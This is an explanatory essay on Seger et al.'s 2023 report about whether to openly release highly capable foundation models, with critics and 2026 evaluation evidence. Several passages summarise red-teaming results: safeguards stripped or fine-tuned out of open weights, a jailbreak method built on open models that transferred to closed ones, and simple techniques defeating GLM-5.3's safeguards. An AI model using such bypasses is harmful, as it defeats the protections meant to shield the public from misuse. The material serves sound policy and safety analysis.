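# "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" (Seger et al., 2023): the report, its critics and the evidence since

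## What the report is and the terms it uses

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, is a report on whether AI developers should let anyone download their most capable models. A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is trained on a broad body of data and can then be adapted to many tasks. The authors argue that developers should not openly release some of the models likely to appear soon, at least at first. Defenders of open release dispute this conclusion.

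Elizabeth Seger, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, led the work and submitted it to a public archive on 29 September 2023. Twelve of the 22 authors list GovAI among their affiliations. The others come from the University of Cambridge, Harvard, the Legal Priorities Project, the Montreal research institute Mila, the Institute for AI Policy & Strategy, the BCG Henderson Institute and a few smaller organisations, except for one who is listed as independent. Irene Solaiman and Toby Shevlane gave feedback, and much of the report's vocabulary for model release comes from them.

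Because the report has 22 authors, its first page states that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. When Filan (2023) raised this in a podcast interview that November, Seger said it applied to her too. The report is therefore a position the group was willing to publish together, and a single sentence from it is weak evidence of what any one author believes.

### The setting in 2023

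Large developers took different approaches to releasing their models in 2023. In March, OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) but withheld the model's architecture, size and training method, citing competition and safety. Customers could use GPT-4 through services from OpenAI or its partner Microsoft, but they could not download it. In July, Anthropic released *Claude 2* (2023) in much the same way, through a website and an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's programs send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

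Meta took the opposite approach, cautiously at first. On 24 February, in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it offered its LLaMA language models for noncommercial use to researchers, who had to apply and were approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The news site CyberScoop, in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, reported that copies spread quickly, making LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public. On 18 July, Meta (2023) released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and use, including businesses, and called it open source.

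### What a developer can release

Publishing the source code of an ordinary program gives other people more or less the whole program. An AI model comes in several pieces, and a developer can publish some and keep the rest. Seger and colleagues give a long guide to these pieces in an appendix. Five of them matter most:

| Component | What it is | What a recipient can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
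| Architecture | Code that sets out the model's structure: its layers and the connections between them | Alone, learn how to train similar models; with the weights, run or adapt this one |
| Weights | The numbers that training adjusts, and that determine how an input becomes an output | Alone, nothing; with the architecture, run or fine-tune the model at very low computing cost |
| Inference code | Code that runs the finished model, often with the developer's safety filters in it | Produce outputs, and see how the developer tried to prevent misuse |
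| Training code | Code that defines the architecture and carries out the training | Train the model again from the start, given the data and enough computing power |
| Training data | The text, images or other material that the model learns from | Study what went in; with the architecture and training code, train the model |

(To fine-tune a model is to train it further on new data so as to change what it does.)

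The weights are the expensive part of a model. The computing needed to train a leading model in 2023 cost $10–100 million, according to the estimate used in the report, so if a company publishes its training code but keeps its weights, only large technology firms, states and some well-funded start-ups can afford to produce a usable model from that code. Releasing the weights removes that barrier. They usually fit in less than 256 gigabytes, and people can copy and pass on a file of that size without leaving a trace. A lack of inference code is hardly an obstacle, since a competent developer can write it or have a chatbot write it, and it need not match the original.

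The report calls a model open-source if the public can freely download its architecture and trained weights, even if the developer withholds everything else, including the training data. People can therefore run and alter an "open-source" model without being able to check what it learned from.

### Why the authors set licences aside

Since 1998, programmers had used "open source" in a stricter sense, for software whose licence meets ten criteria. These include permitting derived works and not discriminating against any group of users or field of use. Llama 2's licence does not meet these criteria. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in June 2023, the month before the model's release, must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse. The clause does not apply to companies that passed the threshold later.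 Fortune (2023) described it as little noticed at the launch. Other terms forbid anyone to use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve a rival language model, and an attached policy prohibits many uses, from writing malware to operating critical infrastructure.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defends the older meaning of "open source". In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it said Meta had confused open source with resources "available to some users under some conditions", and asked the company to correct itself.

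Seger and colleagues accept that Llama 2 is not strictly open source, but they set licences aside because they want to know what can happen once strangers have the weights. A developer can hardly trace a breach of terms on a computer it cannot see, and a licence will not deter someone planning a serious attack. They apply the same reasoning to Responsible AI Licences, which forbid particular harmful uses. Setting licences aside seems right for a report about danger, but it would be a poor choice in one about competition, because the 700-million-user clause constrains companies that do obey licences.

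Since 2024, people have usually called models with downloadable weights "open-weight". The term covers the same models as "open-source" does in the report, and it avoids the dispute over what "open-source" means.

### Solaiman's gradient of access

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and making it fully public. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted the generative AI systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels by how their developers first released them. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download.

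At the first level, fully closed, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. DeepMind's language model Gopher was closed, although DeepMind had announced it. The second level is gradual or staged release. At the third, hosted access, people use the model on the developer's servers through a simple front end, as with the image generator Midjourney. The fourth is access through an API, which lets users build the model into their own software and sometimes fine-tune it. At the fifth, the model is downloadable, but the developer withholds something, often the training data. At the sixth, fully open, everything is public, as with GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI. As systems become more open, outside research and auditing get easier and controlling misuse gets harder. Solaiman also found that language models with fewer than six billion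 parameters (roughly, weights) tended to be near the open end, while large companies kept their more powerful ones closed.

Seger and colleagues use "open-source" for the last two levels, except when only approved people may download the model. Solaiman treats "gating", the selection of who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download.

Staged release is also hard to place on a single scale of access, since it describes a timetable more than an amount of access. The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only the smallest version at first because it feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, and the 774-million and full 1.5-billion versions later. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*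 (2019), the company reported that it had found minimal evidence of misuse during this process. Solaiman classifies GPT-2 as a staged release and notes that by 2023 it might count as downloadable.

OpenAI published each size of GPT-2 outright, and a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it. Seger and colleagues propose a more cautious procedure, in which the developer releases larger and larger versions behind an API, watches at each step how people use and misuse them, and adds safeguards before moving on. If the model needs many safeguards, Seger and colleagues see good reason to expect misuse after an open release, because anyone who downloads the model can bypass them.

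### Structured access, research interfaces and gated download

The term "structured access" comes from Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*. It means that a developer lets people use a model while controlling how they interact with it. Shevlane distinguishes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. For example, a developer that does not want its language model giving medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet users and refuse those who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Without them, use controls do little, because anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it.

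Shevlane compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer can withdraw access later, which it cannot do once people have their own copies of the model. In principle, a developer could build such controls into software that runs on the user's own machine, but Shevlane thought remote access was much better suited to the purpose. On Solaiman's gradient, remote access corresponds to hosted and API access, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic sold their best models in 2023.

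Researchers using an ordinary commercial API can send prompts and read answers, but to study how a model works inside, or what it might do after someone modifies it, they need to fine-tune it freely or examine its internals. A research API is meant to give vetted researchers and auditors wider permissions than customers have, while the model stays with the developer. Ben Bucknall, one of the report's 22 authors, had proposed the idea with others, and Seger and colleagues describe it as not yet fully realised. Ten months later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed the shallowness of existing APIs as an obstacle to outside research. Companies have since set up programmes for academics, and *After the Award* (2026) includes OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program in its survey, but admission to a programme does not by itself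 determine how deep the access is. Access to the model may not be enough in any case, since *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says outside evaluators also need information about the model and time to do the tests.

Gated download gives approved recipients the weights to run on their own hardware, so they can do nearly anything an open release would allow. Seger et al. want developers to vet recipients carefully, keep records of them and, where feasible, put a distinct fingerprint in each copy of the weights. Even so, one careless or disloyal recipient can make the weights public, as had quickly happened with LLaMA. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA in the worst position, still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who went looking for it. Solaiman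 had written before the leak that gating is unreliable for downloadable systems but still puts up a barrier.

### "Highly capable", "extreme risk" and the word "frontier"

Seger and colleagues define a highly capable foundation model as one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. They define an extreme risk as a risk of significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, for instance from a new biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. To indicate the scale, they cite earlier work by Shevlane and others on events that kill tens of thousands of people, do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or disrupt society and the political order to a similar degree.

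Neither definition comes with a test, such as a benchmark score or training budget, for when a model becomes highly capable. When Filan remarked that the boundary was unclear, Seger agreed that it was difficult and found it more helpful to start from the risks. In practice, then, the second definition mostly determines which models are at issue, namely those that could cause extreme harm.

Seger et al. deliberately chose "highly capable" over the more common "frontier", which refers to the most advanced models at any given time. A model that could help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous two years later, when better models have overtaken it and it is no longer called frontier. By then more people can also afford to build an equally capable model. They cite estimates that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that an equally powerful model would have cost about $450,000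 by September 2022. Seger still used the term "frontier foundation models" in the interview. The definition excludes narrow systems, but they warn that some of these, such as drug-discovery tools that chemists can use to design toxins, call for similar care.

### The thesis and its limits

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" argues that some highly capable foundation models that developers are likely to build soon may pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of open-sourcing, and that developers should not open-source those models, at least initially. The report does not claim that any model existing in September 2023 was already too risky to open-source.

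"At least initially" leaves room for a later release, once society has better defences or researchers have found safeguards that hold. The report is less clear about timing. Its main text calls it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be capable enough to bring about specific extreme risks, while a footnote to its recommendations says that it makes no predictions about how risky that generation will be. The two passages are compatible if the first is a precaution and not a forecast. Seger described it to Filan in the same way. She thought that no existing system could do this kind of harm, but that it was wise to assume one would be able to before long.

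## The report's case for withholding some models

Seger and colleagues compare open release with access through an API. They examine what open release adds to the danger and whether its benefits could be achieved in other ways. They need to address both because a model could be dangerous to release and still be worth releasing.

### What changes once the weights are public

A developer that hosts a model can filter requests and responses, monitor for abuse and block users. These filters are separate from the model's weights, so anyone with the weights can run the model without them. The 2023 report identified no reliable way to prevent this.

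Fine-tuning gives outsiders even more power. A developer that offers it through an API can inspect the data customers submit, but nobody checks what people do when they fine-tune an open model on their own machines. They could restore an ability the developer had trained out of the model or add a dangerous one, though adding one is harder than removing a filter because it takes suitable data as well as skill and computing power. Even so, tests on the original model cannot establish what altered versions will be able to do. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used Llama 2 and another open model to develop a method of bypassing their safeguards, which also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard.

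The report warns of misuses ranging from scams, political influence campaigns and government surveillance to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Not all of these are extreme risks in the report's sense. A $35 million theft using a cloned voice, for example, is a serious crime but falls far short of hundreds of billions of dollars. The argument rests mostly on weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Seger told Filan that disinformation could also do great harm, for instance by weakening a society's response to a pandemic, but that this harm is diffuse and hard to measure.

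People who mean well can spread harm too. When companies build products on a foundation model, its flaws pass into all of them. A flaw that the developer had fixed can also reappear when a company alters the model, connects it to other software or uses it for a task the developer never tested. A developer can correct a model behind an API for everyone at once, but each user of a downloaded model has to install the fix. Some will not want to, because a safety update often stops a model from doing something, such as producing nude art, whereas updates to ordinary software usually make it work better. The report sets licences aside, but they matter here. Seger said in a summer 2024 interview, Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, that permissive terms help a flawed model get into so many products.

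"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" stresses that nobody can undo an open release. In the 2024 interview, Seger said people overstated this point, since Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub can take a model down, and most people would then struggle to get it. Somebody determined to do serious harm could still find a copy. When her hosts pointed out that a state or a well-funded terrorist group might steal a closed model's weights, she said that withholding a model mostly affects what the general public can do. These points suggest that withholding makes the most difference for people who would hunt for a deleted model but cannot break into an AI company.

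### The cost of running Llama 2

Seger and colleagues argue that even a large model is cheap enough for most criminals to run, and they give figures for Llama-2-70B, the largest version of Llama 2. Meta used 1,720,320 GPU-hours to train it. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing.) At $1–2 per GPU-hour, the training cost about $1.7–3.4 million. The finished model takes up about 129 gigabytes, so it fits on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Anyone can rent such a GPU for about $2 an hour, so running the model costs about $4 an hour.

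Running the model without a break for a year would cost about $35,000, or 1–2% of the training bill. Two chips use 17,520 GPU-hours in a year, which comes to 1% of the bill if a GPU-hour costs the same for running as for training, and 2% if it costs $2 for running and $1 for training. An attacker may need far less than a year's use. The report puts the cost of a 750-word prompt at 0.2 to 6 cents, and suggests that a few answers could be enough for some attacks, such as one that needs a single critical vulnerability.

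The example shows how much cheaper it is to use somebody else's weights than to train your own. It is weaker evidence about the cost of running a dangerous model, since Seger et al. did not think Llama 2 was dangerous, and a more capable model might need many more chips. They concede that running a model at a very large scale, as mass disinformation might require, takes a lot of computing power. But they expect computing to keep getting cheaper and more people to learn the necessary skills.

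### Software bugs and model flaws

Advocates of openness have a good reply from computer security, where publishing a program's code, and even its vulnerabilities, often helps defenders more than attackers because defenders find and fix the holes. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether this also holds for AI. They use "offence-defence balance" to mean whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which researchers who published similar models had used arguments from computer security. Seger and colleagues take five factors from Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis.

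"Counterfactual possession" means that people would get the knowledge even without publication. Software bugs are plentiful and fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well find one anyway, and keeping a bug secret achieves little. Withholding a leading model achieves more, because few attackers could train one themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make. That is a sensible way to choose a norm, but a company deciding about one model still has competitors who may not follow it.

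Attackers also need to be able to use what they get. A written account of a bug may be useless to someone who cannot write code to exploit it, though almost anyone can use ready-made exploit code. Released weights are more like the ready-made code because they contain the results of the training. Seger and colleagues think a graduate-level course in machine learning is enough to prepare someone for fine-tuning. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use its contents but could not have produced them.

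The number of extra people who will work on defences is the factor that most favours openness, for models as well as for software. Filan gave the example of KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go. Outside researchers found that otherwise weak programs could confuse it. KataGo's developers tried to fix this, while the researchers tested the fixes and published the results. Seger called such help a huge benefit of open development. But by then the two groups had already gone through several rounds of fixes and tests, which suggests that a flaw in a model can be hard to remove.

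Problems with AI models may have no effective solution. Programmers can often patch a software bug within weeks, and the patch removes it completely. Researchers may not know what inside an AI model causes a failure, or be able to remove a bias the model learned from its training data. Because a language model's answers vary by chance, a fix can make a bad answer rare but still possible. Some misuse has no technical fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise each other by voice.

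Even a good fix helps only where it is installed. The owner of a website can fix it for all visitors at once, and many programs update themselves. But developers can't push an update to model weights that other people have downloaded, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old version.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would be bad for security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. Seger and colleagues go further, arguing that open release will probably tilt the balance towards attackers as models become more capable and complex. They too call this conclusion tentative, because the balance depends on the model, its uses and the components the developer releases, and because defences may improve. They are more confident that open-sourcing AI favours attackers more than open-sourcing software does. But software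 is an unusually good case for openness, so this could be true even if open models helped defenders on balance.

The analysis also covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe say that a publication can make misuse worse and still be worthwhile for its other benefits.

### The benefits of openness and their substitutes

Seger and colleagues examine three benefits that people expect from open-source software: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over the technology.

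Outside experts can catch flaws that a developer misses and hold the developer to account. For simple bugs, such as a data leak, the report argues that a developer can get much of this help by paying people who report them. Openness helps more with complex problems, since a model may have abilities that appear only after somebody modifies it, and nobody knows in advance where to look. Instead of open-sourcing, the report proposes staged release, "safety bounties" for anyone who reports a new danger, professional red teams (testers who try to make a model misbehave), and auditors who get access through a research API or gated download. In the one bounty trial it describes, OpenAI received more than 1,500 submissions about ChatGPT, but few seemed to go beyond what its own testers had already found. This may be because those testers had been thorough or because outsiders cannot find much through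 an ordinary interface.

Progress comes in three kinds in the report, and openness helps them unequally:

- Integration progress means finding new uses for a model and fitting it into other products. The authors think openness helps most here, because other developers can adapt the model and test it thoroughly inside their product. Their substitutes are plug-ins, which connect a model to other services, and gated downloads for identified developers.
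- Safety progress needs different access for different research. Measuring a model's abilities often takes only an API. Alignment research, which tries to make models act on human values and preferences, usually requires fine-tuning, and interpretability research, on how models work inside, requires almost full access. The authors discount this last need because interpretability methods did not yet work on the largest models, and because some outside researchers lacked the computing power to run such models. Both reasons could weaken with time. They suggest research APIs, prizes of millions or even billions of dollars for breakthroughs, and agreements by leading companies to spend a share of profits or research hours on safety.
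- Capability progress means building more powerful models. Openness helps less here, since outsiders lack the computing power, data and staff. The authors would count faster progress of this kind as a benefit only if it did more for good uses than for dangerous ones. Their main substitute is collaboration with trusted partners.

As for control, supporters often say that open release "democratises" AI. Seger had already co-written a paper on this word, and told Filan that this was partly to push back against AI companies that used it to mean "use our product". It can mean that more people use AI, help develop it, share the profits, or have a say in how society governs it. Open release helps most with development, although outsiders still cannot afford to train a leading model, and the original developer can use outsiders' improvements in its own products. It also helps people adapt a model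 to their own uses, but most also need a convenient interface. Some people can benefit without any access, as when patients receive medicines found by a drug-discovery system. Profits spread more widely if users pay nothing to the developer and competitors can build on its model, though this effect is weaker for the most expensive models.

Open release does least for governance, since it gives the general public hardly any say. It can even conflict with democratic governance because, as Seger pointed out to Filan, a democratic process might decide that a model was too risky to release. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) later argued similarly in *Open-Access AI* that open weights are no panacea for democratisation, innovation or accountability.

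To distribute control by other means, Seger and colleagues suggest regulation, citizens' assemblies, democratically chosen oversight boards, promises to give away windfall profits, and a "golden share" that would let a committee representing the public outvote all other shareholders. These are the least convincing substitutes in the report because, apart from regulation, they mostly depend on companies agreeing to give up power, whereas people who have downloaded a model can use it without asking anyone.

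Seger et al. acknowledge that their alternatives have drawbacks. A developer could pick friendly auditors or favour researchers who support its interests, which would let it control what outsiders can study. To prevent this, they suggest that an independent body, perhaps the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, should decide who gets access. Staged release delays the benefits of a model and lets competitors take customers. Recipients of a gated download can leak the model. Companies might use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors, and regulators could end up serving the industry they oversee.

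### The five recommendations

| Addressed to | What the report asks |
| --- | --- |
| Developers and governments | Accept that the dangers of open-sourcing will rule it out for some highly capable models, at least at first, and by default release such models in other ways |
| Developers | Assess the risks rigorously before open-sourcing a model, including how people might alter it, and let testers fine-tune it |
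| Developers | Work out why they want to open-source a model, and consider less risky ways to achieve the same goals |
| Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities | Agree on detailed standards for when to release which components |
| Governments | Oversee open-source models, and enforce risk assessment and safety measures when the stakes are high enough |

According to the report, a lot depends on governments because companies are unlikely to do the rest voluntarily. Liability law would make developers pay for harm they could have foreseen or avoided. It is flexible, but it applies only after the event, and a court may find it hard to hold a developer responsible for what a criminal did with its model. Regulation, such as requiring developers to get a licence before release, is the only way to enforce the rules in advance, but it costs more to comply with. The report supports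 using liability to complement regulation but does not recommend a particular mix.

Much of this is hard to disagree with. In a footnote, the report reduces its claim to the view that developers should assess a model's risks and be willing to withhold it if the risks outweigh the benefits. Seger said on the podcast Hear This Idea that the vast majority of people at workshops she attended accepted that such a model might exist one day. They disagreed about when, and about how capable it would have to be. The report sets no threshold, so two developers could follow its advice and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

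### How much evidence a precaution needs

The report assumes as a precaution that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks, though it makes no forecast about them. Seger and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to the speed of progress, the difficulty of verifying that a model is safe, and abilities that developers had discovered only after release. They also cite a warning from Anthropic that models might substantially help people misuse biology within two to three years.

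In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn (2023) checked the report's citations on biological risk and found no experiment that compared a language model with a web search. In the experiment most cited in other work, students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic, but no second group tried the same with a search engine. Anthropic did make the comparison in its warning but did not publish the data. Commenters replied that the report does not call for a ban on existing models, and quoted the footnote to its recommendations. They were right, but their reply did not provide the missing evidence. In 2023 the biological part of the case rested largely on expert judgement about future models. There was little measurement of marginal risk, which is the danger that open weights add to what people can already do.

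### Openness or the model itself

*To open-source or to not open-source*, a response on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the report and called its recommendations modest and reasonable. But the author found many of the risks in the report hard to tell apart from those of building and deploying capable models at all, and asked whether keeping models closed would prevent the more serious risks.

Seger and colleagues had partly answered this in another footnote. They write that open-sourcing is not to blame for malicious use, which can also happen if malicious people build the model themselves or if a model behind an API has poor safeguards. They say open release makes it worse by spreading dangerous capabilities to more people and lowering the barriers to misuse, but they don't say in the footnote how much worse.

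Filan asked Seger whether a model that is too dangerous to open-source is also too dangerous to make. Seger accepted that there was an argument for this. But she thought a coordinated pause unlikely and wanted a plan in case development continued, since it is easier to keep people safe if the most dangerous models are not widely distributed. More capable models might also bring greater benefits.

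A later essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, estimates that releasing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation (averaged over possible outcomes) than if all such models were closed and had good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from an added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by the author's figure killed around 30 million people. A chance of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so the total assumes a higher chance or some deadlier pandemics. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain. It also depends on how good the closed models' safeguards are, because openness adds less danger if people can easily misuse closed models too.

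The LessWrong response also asked whether anyone could prevent leaks. Seger and colleagues expect leaks to be frequent, yet none of their five recommendations covers protecting withheld weights. Seger later said on Hear This Idea that policymakers should not rely on release decisions alone, because models will get out anyway. Withholding a model may therefore only delay its spread, which fits the report's phrase "at least initially". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) puts the lead of closed models over open-weight ones at about six months, which leaves little time to build the "societal resilience" that, according to the report, could make a later release safe.

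## The main points of dispute, and the evidence to 2026

Seger and colleagues argued mainly about models that nobody had built yet. By late 2026, developers had built some that came close to the description and government institutes had tested them, so test results are now relevant to much of the dispute.

### Have models reached the danger threshold?

Seger and colleagues assumed as a precaution that such models would arrive soon. In 2024 there was still little sign of them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that reviewed open weights that year, found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

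The evidence on cyberattacks has changed sharply since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it contained no weak path for a model to find, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times out of 11 but took nearly three times as long. The models had some help, because their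 cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's view that both models are "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI calls a model Critical if it can, without human help, build working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. This is close to the attacks on critical infrastructure that worried Seger and colleagues. But an undefended simulation is an easier target than a well-guarded real system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test by the security firm Irregular that included real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" class.

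Nobody outside OpenAI can download either model, so these results matter for open weights only if open models catch up. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested some of the leading open models. They used an older AISI network called The Last Ones, which includes a deliberate route in. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 attempts and an average of 22 steps. Three months later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, finished once in 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps. By then the best American models averaged 28.5.

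Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading models at building attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. It never achieved the most serious outcome, letting an attacker run any code on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights.

In August another Beijing company, Z.ai, announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other tests point the same way. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries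 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The research group Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that, when given Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, the model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

Several groups have estimated how many months open models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open model with closed models that scored about the same, then counted the months between their releases. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) made a similar comparison for that model, and Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026) made one for its successor, GLM-5.3.

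| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Lag of open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| AISI, on models of January–September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
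| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Each figure is based on a few models, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open ones because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. I would not infer a trend from the table, but the lag has stayed under a year. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model would match it around May or June 2027.

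Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one long attempt at a test network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. But general benchmarks do not measure how much a model helps with weapons. The paper also compares two expert reviews from that period, by the RAND Corporation and the US National Academies. The reviewers disagreed about how urgent the danger was, but agreed that making a biological weapon with AI still took substantial expertise. When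 CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 in 2026, the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did, but CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct. A controlled trial comparing novices who do laboratory work with a leading open model to novices who have only a web search would provide far better evidence of marginal risk.

Cyberattacks provide some evidence of real harm. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It also said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capability. Open weights therefore seem to be making ordinary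 cybercrime faster and cheaper, which is a real marginal risk but far less severe than the report's extreme risks.

### Can open weights be made safe enough?

Some developers hope to publish weights that stay safe whoever uses them, either because the model is too weak to do serious harm even if someone retrains it for that purpose, or because it never learned the dangerous material. The report's second recommendation is that developers let testers fine-tune a model before its release.

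OpenAI did something close to this before August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. Even then it performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

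The study shows that a developer can follow the recommendation and still publish. Its findings are limited because OpenAI was judging its own product and later attackers may have better methods. Also, if every developer compares its new model with those already public, capability can rise a little with each release without any single release looking dangerous.

To keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters and filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much later training on such material as models with earlier kinds of safeguard, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through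 a search tool, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective for open-weight models that work with proteins, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

Filtering is probably better suited to biology than to hacking. A chatbot without detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens can still be useful to most people, but the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it.

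The strongest open models of 2026 had weaker protection than these experiments suggest is possible. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without openly malicious framing. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these measures, only the training changes the weights, and AISI says people with the weights can often reverse such training easily. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

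CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards intact, so it treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. To show that a leading model is safe to publish, independent testers would have to retrain it as an attacker would before release and report how dangerous it became.

### Do the alternatives deliver what openness does?

Seger and colleagues expected structured access to provide many of the benefits of openness at less risk. Whether it does depends on how much access companies actually give to outsiders.

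Anthropic offers the clearest example of structured access. In November 2026, it released one underlying model in two forms, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic keeps the weights in both cases.

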